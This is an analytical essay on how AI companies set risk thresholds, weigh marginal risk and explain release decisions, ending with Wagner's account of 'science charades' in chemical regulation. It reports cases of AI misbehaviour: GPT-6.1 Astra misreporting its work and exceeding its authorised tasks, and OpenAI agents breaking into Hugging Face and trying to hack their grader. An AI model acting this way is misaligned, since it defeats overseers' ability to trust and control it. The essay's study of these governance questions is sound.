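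The subject has since returned in OpenAI's other framework, which lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risk categories. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has not set any capability levels for this category, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies could read the same research on persuasion, but they differed over whether this kind of harm should be able to hold up a release.

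### How severe, and compared with what?

OpenAI's two documents define severe harm very differently. The *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the second definition but not the first.

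OpenAI wrote the document with the lower bar to meet legal requirements. It says it chose the higher bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. These are policy reasons, and someone who thought 200 deaths should be enough to stop a launch would not be making a scientific mistake.

Anthropic gives no general figure. Its policy concerns harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it refers more specifically to events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people a given weapon would kill, but how many possible deaths should call for special precautions is a value judgement.

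A company also has to choose a baseline, because criminals could do some harm without its model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the example of a world in which the best AI models date from 2023. Suppose researchers test 100 people with some training on a laboratory task, and five succeed with the tools of 2021, fifteen with the AI models of 2023, and twenty with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by only a third compared with 2023, so the size of the increase depends on which year the company chooses.

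Comparing each model with an early, fixed year helps a company notice gradual increases. If it compared each model only with its predecessor, the number of successes could rise from 5 to 25 in four steps of 5 without any one step looking important enough to act on.

### From a harm to a test score

Companies can't test directly whether a model will cause an epidemic, so they test for abilities that would make one more likely. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce it. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a single sentence, and most phrases in it combine something researchers can study with something OpenAI had to choose.

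| Words in the threshold | What evidence can show | What the company chose |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | How much better people do with the model than without it | How much better is "meaningful" |
| "novice" actors | How people with basic technical training perform | To draw this line at help for novices, and a higher one at help for experts |
| "enables them to create" | Which stages of the work the model helps them complete | To treat making a weapon, rather than planning one, as the point of danger |
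| "known biological or chemical threats" | Which agents scientists have already described | To put new agents under the Critical threshold |

Choosing novices for the first threshold is easy to defend because they far outnumber trained biologists. But someone who thought one skilled attacker was more dangerous than a thousand unskilled ones might have set that threshold differently.

Companies that fear the same thing can also set different thresholds. Both OpenAI and Anthropic worry that AI could speed up AI research until new dangers arrive faster than people can deal with them. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic set its threshold at two years of normal progress in one. (Each company also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do its researchers' work.) OpenAI has a lower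 threshold as well, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Research may show how fast AI is improving, but it has not shown that oversight fails when progress is two or five times as fast.

Even "doubling" the pace of progress required a choice of baseline. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a ninefold yearly increase in a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold yearly increase (9 × 9). Suppose that progress without AI's help had slowed to threefold a year, and that AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools would fit two years of unaided progress (3 × 3 = 9) into one, doubling the pace people would manage alone, but progress would be no faster than it was in the past. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this case would not cross the threshold,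 because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. Someone more worried about people's dependence on AI for research than about runaway acceleration could reasonably have decided the opposite.

After defining the ability, the company needs a test and a cut-off. OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Specialists wrote its biological tests, which cover five stages from forming an idea to releasing the weapon. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work such as laboratory studies. The *Preparedness Framework* contains no figures for the cut-offs. To set each cut-off, the company has to guess how test scores relate to real ability and decide how early to raise the alarm.

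In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold, because the science of testing was not mature enough to justify a precise figure. These are good technical reasons, but the change makes the company's decisions harder to check. Outsiders can check whether a model passed a cut-off the company fixed before anyone knew the score, but if the company decides afterwards what the scores mean, they have to trust its judgement or redo the analysis.

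### When the tests don't settle it

Explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic reported that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

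Anthropic says it put the stronger safeguards in place in doubtful cases. OpenAI has a similar practice. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It tightened its precautions before concluding in September that Astra had reached that level. Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt means judging that an unnecessary safeguard is a less serious mistake than a missing one, which is the comparison of errors behind the cut-off formula. Both companies deserve some credit for this caution.

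"Cannot rule out" still needs a standard of proof, because nobody can rule out anything completely. Neither company's framework gives a figure, such as 95%, for how sure its experts must be that a model is below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently reaching such a conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not be relying on those assessments alone.

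The standard of proof also affects how thoroughly a company tests its models. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as making several attempts and keeping the best one. It believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated the models. Researchers could check that belief by repeating the tests, but deciding whether the risk was small enough to leave the tests as they were required a judgement about how much error was acceptable.

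Outside experts may not accept the company's standard. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report that put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR, which had also seen some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and objected to the rigour of the argument on several points. Better analysis might answer those objections, but deciding whether a "very low" risk of catastrophe is low enough would still require a value judgement.

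### When are the safeguards good enough?

Before OpenAI releases a model that has crossed a threshold, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Much of the evidence for this is measurable, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how long people take to get around its restrictions, and how quickly the company notices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get past its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Whether that is sufficient, even alongside filters and monitoring, depends on what could happen in the other 8.5% of cases and how much of that risk OpenAI is willing to accept.

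*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework tells staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. But an essay posted at the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state the level of assurance the company needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A level of assurance could be, for example, that no more than one in 1,000 determined attackers should succeed within a month. Outsiders could see if OpenAI missed a target like that, but it is difficult to show that a company has failed to minimise a risk "sufficiently".

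Anthropic uses similar language. For weapons that already exist, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

A company also has to decide whom its safeguards must stop. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that they did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic can check how many employees have access, but it had to choose how small the danger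 must be before the standard could exclude it.

OpenAI now hopes to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case would make it easier to see how the evidence supports the conclusion, but somebody still has to decide what "safe enough" means before engineers can argue that a model meets that standard.

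### Who makes the final decision?

Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a board committee provides oversight, but the company's leadership has a good deal of power. OpenAI defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a person they designate. The leadership appoints the group's members, who serve for one year, and its chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. The leadership can also act without waiting for the group's advice, and is responsible for "accepting any residual risks", an unusually frank description of a value judgement. The board can reverse a decision where necessary.

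At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They report their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board. Anthropic usually doesn't need either body's approval, but it needs explicit approval from both when an important part of its case is that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

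The Trust can also demand an outside review and has to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange one only if both a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Google DeepMind gives the final say to internal councils.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists assess the risk and executives decide whether to accept it. This resembles the division between risk analysis and risk evaluation in risk management standards, but in practice the specialists also do some of the evaluation. OpenAI's advisory group has to say whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Its recommendation to the chief executive can therefore contain a value judgement, and an executive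 who defers to the experts may not realise that the experts have made one.

### Why the thresholds describe abilities and not risks

A company could avoid much of this by setting a risk threshold, which would openly state the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who proposed the general form of such limits in 2024, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to what people care about. The main drawback is that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds should play a more direct part in those decisions.

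A company or regulator setting a risk threshold has to weigh harms against benefits, for instance when a model that could help a terrorist could also help to develop vaccines. It has to decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, since a risk that is cheap to remove is harder to excuse than one that would cost billions to remove. It also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If the limit is 1% and experts put the risk between 0.1% and 3%, a cautious decision-maker will use the 3% figure, and a less cautious one will use a figure in the middle.

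The companies have a serious case for basing thresholds on a model's abilities rather than on the estimated probability of harm. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and any estimate depends on guesses about what criminals will attempt and how well other defences will work. A figure such as "0.3% a year" could seem more precise than it is, and a company under pressure to release a model could adjust the guesses until the figure fell below the limit. A test of whether a model can find security flaws involves fewer guesses, other people can repeat it, and it can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

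This argument is a good reason not to let an unreliable estimate decide a release, but a weaker reason not to state a limit at all. A company can say that it would refuse to add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, even if it can only guess how close a model comes to that limit. Others could then dispute the figure, whereas without such a statement they have to infer the limit. Anthropic's experience also suggests that capability thresholds are harder to measure than their supporters hoped, so their advantage over risk thresholds may be smaller than it looked in 2023.

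Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. The people who would suffer most from an engineered epidemic are mostly not the developer's customers or shareholders, and the developer profits from a higher risk limit. A government is at least supposed to act for all of them, and voters can remove it. It may know less than the company about what a model can do, but it doesn't need that knowledge to decide how much risk the public should bear. For now, laws such as California's leave that decision to the companies.

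### Counting only the added risk

The value judgements in the frameworks are most explicit where they deal with competition. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, including, for example, the risk from rivals' similar models. It can be very different from the overall risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and 2% once five companies sell equally capable models with equally good safeguards. If one company withdraws its model, attackers turn to the other four, and the chance stays at about 2%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing, although the five together have doubled the risk.

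GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

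Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and described the new version's main principle as flexibility.

Anthropic's argument combines a prediction with a value judgement. The prediction is that the world would be less safe if the company stopped, which depends on how rivals would respond and on whether Anthropic is more careful than they are. The value judgement is that it's acceptable to impose a serious risk on people because somebody else would impose it anyway, and a person could reject this judgement even if they believed the prediction.

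This disagreement is easy to find in the policy, unlike in a bare statement that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk overall, even if the marginal risk is small, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it relies on marginal risk when the overall risk is high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

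OpenAI allows for competition more narrowly. It may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's safeguards could still fall close to those of its least careful rival, and the standard of adequate protection would then depend partly on that rival's choices.

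A marginal comparison treats what other companies do as fixed. Anthropic defines it as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, each of the five companies could call the risks from the other four unavoidable, although together they could avoid all of the added risk. Anthropic tries to address this by promising to delay development where necessary in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its main competitors can make such a case, it will at least match their precautions. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation.

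## How have AI companies explained particular release decisions?

AI companies had to explain release decisions before they had safety frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible English, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It released the bigger versions one at a time over the next nine months. By the end, it had found that readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more convincing than that of the next size down, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Neither finding could show how much fake news would have been too much. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

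Anthropic finished the first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. Two years later he said "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but called the decision "not totally clear-cut", according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

In the same interview, Amodei called the dangers of AI "an empirical question" that Anthropic could answer only by building and studying powerful systems. A model's capabilities are a matter of fact. But building a dangerous system to find out how dangerous it is may expose other people to the danger, and evidence alone can't show whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

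### Claude Mythos Preview and its public successor

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations. Its main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws on its own, which the company said exceeded that of all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic added that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

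Anthropic published its evidence in a 244-page model card, a document in which a developer reports a model's test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not making available commercially.

Someone could accept everything in the 244 pages and still want a different decision. Anthropic could have kept the model to itself, or released it to everyone so that attackers and defenders got it at the same time. It chose to give defenders a head start, which meant choosing which defenders to include. The partners that WaveSpeed lists include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Starting with companies like these makes practical sense, because a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who runs it. But a small bank that competes with JPMorganChase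 got no such help with its own software, and no test of the model could show that the small bank should have to wait.

Anthropic openly said that it aimed to help defenders, so the restriction is a weak example of technical framing. The general release that followed in June is harder to classify. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to organisations that already had the Preview, and said it was working with the US government on that release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

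The models were still at least as good at hacking, so the case for release had to rest on the safeguards. Anthropic could have changed its answer because its filters had improved or because it had become more willing to accept risk, and the word "sufficient" is consistent with either explanation.

In a later post, from October, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was candid about the company's own loss, but the delay also meant that programmers at a hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use the model to look for flaws in the hospital's systems.

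### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also reports an improvement. The model was less prone to "model laziness", meaning it gave up less often when a task became hard.

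The remarks by OpenAI's Saachi Jain about a "bar" and a "trade-off" suggest two different ways of deciding. A bar is a minimum standard of honesty that the model must meet regardless of improvements elsewhere, whereas a trade-off allows a large enough improvement elsewhere to make up for a shortfall in honesty.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that out of 100 long tasks, the old model finishes 70 and gives a false report of its work on 2, while the new model finishes 80 and gives a false report on 4. If the bar is at most 3 false reports, the new model fails, and it would fail even if it finished all 100 tasks. Under a trade-off, the new model's ten extra finished tasks are weighed against its two extra false reports, so it is better as long as one false report does less harm than five finished tasks do good. Someone who uses the model to draft slides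 might well accept that trade-off, but someone who lets it alter a payroll database probably would not.

The published accounts don't settle whether OpenAI made a trade-off or applied a minimum standard. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* suggests a trade-off, since it says OpenAI described a need to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* suggests a minimum standard, since it reports that the model fell short of the company's "deployment thresholds".

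Outsiders could not check the measurements either. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out. The Preparedness Framework is little help, because deception and exceeding instructions are not among the three kinds of ability it tracks.

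Even a cautious decision needs an explanation. Shelving the model protected people from its false reports but deprived others of a more persistent assistant. Since a single launch serves every customer, OpenAI also had to choose one standard for all of them, like the laboratory in Jeffrey's example that certifies the same vaccine for children and monkeys. OpenAI could have published the scores, the standard and the reason for the standard without giving anyone access to the model. It may have had good reasons for all these choices, but it published too little for outsiders to tell how much of the decision was based on measurement.

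### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers new kinds of weapons.

"Has not crossed the threshold" sounds like a finding about a model's ability, and it partly is. Specialists can test how well a model plans experiments or designs molecules, but they have to infer from these safer tasks whether it could help anyone make a new weapon, and two specialists could infer different things from the same scores.

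Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the experts must be before they clear a model. Suppose they thought there was a 5% chance that this one had crossed the threshold. Under the cut-off formula, a company that considered a missed danger 9 times as bad as a false alarm would clear the model, and one that considered it 99 times as bad would not. Of all the decisions here, this one takes the form that most easily hides a value judgement, because readers can't tell from "not crossed" that anyone weighed the two errors. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the model, and if its experts were almost certain, the weights would hardly have mattered.

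### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's two essays on the speed of AI development are a different kind of document because they argue for a policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A later estimate by the evaluator METR gave this some support. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

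The other reason was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group, equally out of control, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

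The break-in happened, but the forecast is a guess that no experiment could safely test. Amodei presented it as one, with phrases such as "in my opinion" and "it's my worry". He also stated his value judgements openly. He called it "reckless" to build AI too fast, but argued that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and counted more time for public deliberation as a benefit of going slower.

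One part of the plan does lend itself to technical framing. Amodei wanted companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. An evaluator can confirm that a company spent eight weeks on safety work and fixed the faults it found. But confirming that eight weeks was adequate requires a judgment about how much remaining danger is acceptable, and an evaluator's approval could make that judgment look like an audit result.

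On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Earlier in the year Anthropic had paused some training and testing in response to particular events. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes pauses after three incidents disclosed in July. No incident prompted the pretraining delay. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He presented the delay as a choice about standards and did not claim that a test had required it.

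Anthropic used the six-week delay in training its next model for work that others could in principle check. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort, but it's hard to say how much the work improved safety without knowing how many serious problems remained.

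Amodei also explained that six weeks was a "substantial" delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This explanation addresses how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, not how long the safety work needs. Anthropic did say it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

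Other numbers in the plan also depend on judgement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Trying a shorter wait may show how much waiting slows progress and whether it uncovers problems, but a government would still have to decide how much progress to give up to avoid each problem.

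In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes "it is possible to build AI safely". Amodei wrote that the company would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei did not explain the third reason, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false. Mowshowitz also asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This question separates the reasons, because a pause that included China would remove the worry about authoritarian states getting there first. Anyone who still opposed the pause would have to rely on the benefits and on the belief that AI can be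 made safe.

### "Some bad things happening"

In an interview published on 4 October 2026, Politico asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how OpenAI differed from Anthropic. He replied that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Politico also posted the quote, and Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reproduces the post.

Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* quotes Altman as refusing a trade that would mean no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", because people would do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI. Altman also valued people's "agency", their freedom to use AI for their own purposes, and called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits.

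Altman said that OpenAI's models would do some harm and that the harm was worth it, rather than claiming that tests had shown them to be safe. This is nearly the opposite of technical framing, because anyone can disagree with his judgment without learning how to evaluate a model.

Altman's answer is weaker on facts, because he claimed that the benefits exceed the harms by "orders of magnitude" but estimated neither. Even if the benefits were 100 times the harms, the time a programmer saves would not compensate a retired couple who lose their savings to an automated scam. Adam Carlson, a pollster whom Common Dreams quotes, complained that Altman talked about accepting bad things "without specifying exactly what you mean".

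Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* reports that Altman does not accept the most extreme risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI systems. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* describes a separate interview with Fortune, in which he said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

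That is a risk threshold in the sense that Koessler and colleagues recommend, since it names a harm and a probability, but it is very loose. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Altman's rejection of 10% doesn't show whether he would accept 1%, which would still mean 80 million. The assurance that OpenAI has not taken a 10% risk is a factual claim that nobody can verify, so even a speaker who is open about the limit can be too confident in saying that the company is within it.

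### How the explanations compare

| Decision | What tests or events showed | What the company still had to choose | How it explained that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | Convincing text, no strong evidence of misuse | How much possible misuse to risk | Openly, as an uncertain experiment |
| Mythos Preview, restricted | Exceptional skill at hacking | Who should have it first | Openly, as help for defenders |
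| Fable 5, general release | How well the safeguards worked | How many failures to accept | Partly, as a matter of better safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | More deception, less "laziness" | How much honesty to require | By mentioning both a bar and a trade-off, with too little detail to judge |
| Mythos 5.2, higher biology threshold | What the model could do in safer tasks | How much doubt to tolerate | As a verdict on the model's ability |
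| Pretraining, delayed | No new incident | How long to wait, and for what | Openly, as a higher standard |

AI companies don't always present release decisions as technical questions. Altman and Amodei were most open when they talked about AI in general, where an admission commits them to little. Altman can accept "some bad things" without saying how many scams would keep a particular model off the market, and Amodei can call for more caution without saying what level of risk would make Anthropic stop. When a decision concerned one model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra and the biology verdict, the companies relied more on bars and thresholds. A stated limit would have been most useful in those decisions, because other people could have compared it with the test results.

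Some of this has an innocent explanation, because an essay or interview gives a chief executive room to discuss values, while a system card exists to report tests. Six decisions by two companies are also too few to establish a pattern, particularly since the companies chose which decisions to publicise.

The companies made all six decisions themselves, and outsiders had few ways to challenge them. Researchers who disagreed with OpenAI in 2019 could try to build a model like GPT-2, but doing the same for the largest models is no longer realistic. Only organisations on Anthropic's list could try Mythos Preview. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They can question the company's account of the facts but have no public mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked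 whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Courts and legislatures can intervene, though mostly to stop a release. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, and he later asked for a temporary injunction to keep it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A customer who thought OpenAI had been too cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra could complain or go to a competitor, but people who might be harmed by a model they never use don't have that option.

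Anthropic's training delay shows that a company's explanation can be more credible when it is owed to investors. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay before Amodei's essay. In October, before its shares went on sale, it told investors in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned them that safety measures could cost it revenue. Tech Trenches is sceptical of nearly everything else about the delay, but believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

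## Why do experts and institutions present policy choices as technical?

Anthropic described its training delay to investors in a prospectus and to everyone else in an essay. How people explain a decision depends partly on who is listening and what those listeners can do to them. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) applied this idea to the American agencies that set limits on poisonous chemicals. She argued that agencies "exaggerate the contributions made by science in setting toxic standards" to avoid answering for the underlying policy decisions, a practice she called the science charade.

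### From honest mistake to cover story

Wagner sorted her cases by how much the officials knew. In an *unintentional* charade, officials hand the whole job to scientists, who fill gaps in the evidence with their own preferences and may not notice. One of her examples is the EPA's 1978 limit on lead in the air. The agency first needed a safe level of lead in the blood. It judged that haemoglobin starts to fall at 40 micrograms per decilitre and nerve damage starts at 50, so it wanted a level below 40. It picked 30 and cited "prudent health policy", although Wagner thought anything from 30 to 38 was equally plausible.

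Next the agency had to decide how much a given amount of lead in the air adds to the lead in people's blood. Studies put the ratio between 1 and 2, and the agency picked 2. That choice halves the amount of lead allowed in the air, compared with a ratio of 1, because each unit of lead in the air is assumed to add twice as much to the blood. Both choices were cautious and defensible, but the agency presented them as conclusions from medical studies.

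Other scientists respond to such gaps by asking for more research, which also treats a policy question as scientific. Wagner calculated that by 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards they needed under laws that called for a scientific basis.

In an *intentional* charade, senior officials know they are making a policy choice but describe it as science. In the late 1970s, the EPA's scientists could justify an ozone limit anywhere from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House staff worried about the cost of a strict limit, while health advocates inside the agency wanted to keep the existing 0.08. Douglas Costle, who ran the EPA, settled on 0.12. He told an interviewer in 1981 that whatever number he picked, people could have argued for another, and that the choice "was a value judgment". The EPA's published explanation contained about fifteen pages of scientific justification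 and four sentences on economic effects.

In a *premeditated* charade, officials make the decision first and look for supporting science afterwards. Formaldehyde caused cancer in rats, but products containing it made up about 8% of America's gross national product. The EPA dropped the chemical as a priority in July 1981, during a summer in which its officials held closed meetings with the industry. In February 1982 John Todhunter, an assistant administrator at the agency, concluded in a memorandum that the evidence did not show a significant risk to people. He told Congress that colleagues had said when he arrived that the agency had no plans to regulate formaldehyde beyond a two-year study of exposure. The EPA reversed its position in 1984, after hearings in Congress and a change of leadership. One study that Wagner cites found that the newer data had, if anything, weakened the case for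 regulation in the meantime.

The evidence about motives is stronger in some of these cases than in others. Costle admitted what he had done. The evidence against the formaldehyde decision is circumstantial but strong. The lead standard doesn't fit Wagner's definition well, because scientists who don't notice a policy choice can hardly be hiding it to escape blame.

### Why outsiders miss the choices

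Readers often miss the policy choices in an agency's reasoning, even though agencies publish it. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (Wagner, 2003) explains why. It depicts standard-setting as a zigzag between questions that research can answer and questions that it can't. Wagner's example is a limit on a cancer-causing chemical in drinking water, which she had worked through in more detail in 1995.

| Question | What settles it |
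|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable, for example one cancer per million people? | Policy |
| Should the agency count all tumours in the test animals, or only malignant ones? | Policy |
| What dose gives tumours to half the mice? | Experiment |
| How does the risk fall as the dose falls? | Policy, within the range that scientists find plausible |
| How much more sensitive are people than mice? | Policy, within a plausible range |
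| How much water does an adult drink in a day? | Measurement |
| How much of the chemical does the body absorb? | Policy, within a plausible range |

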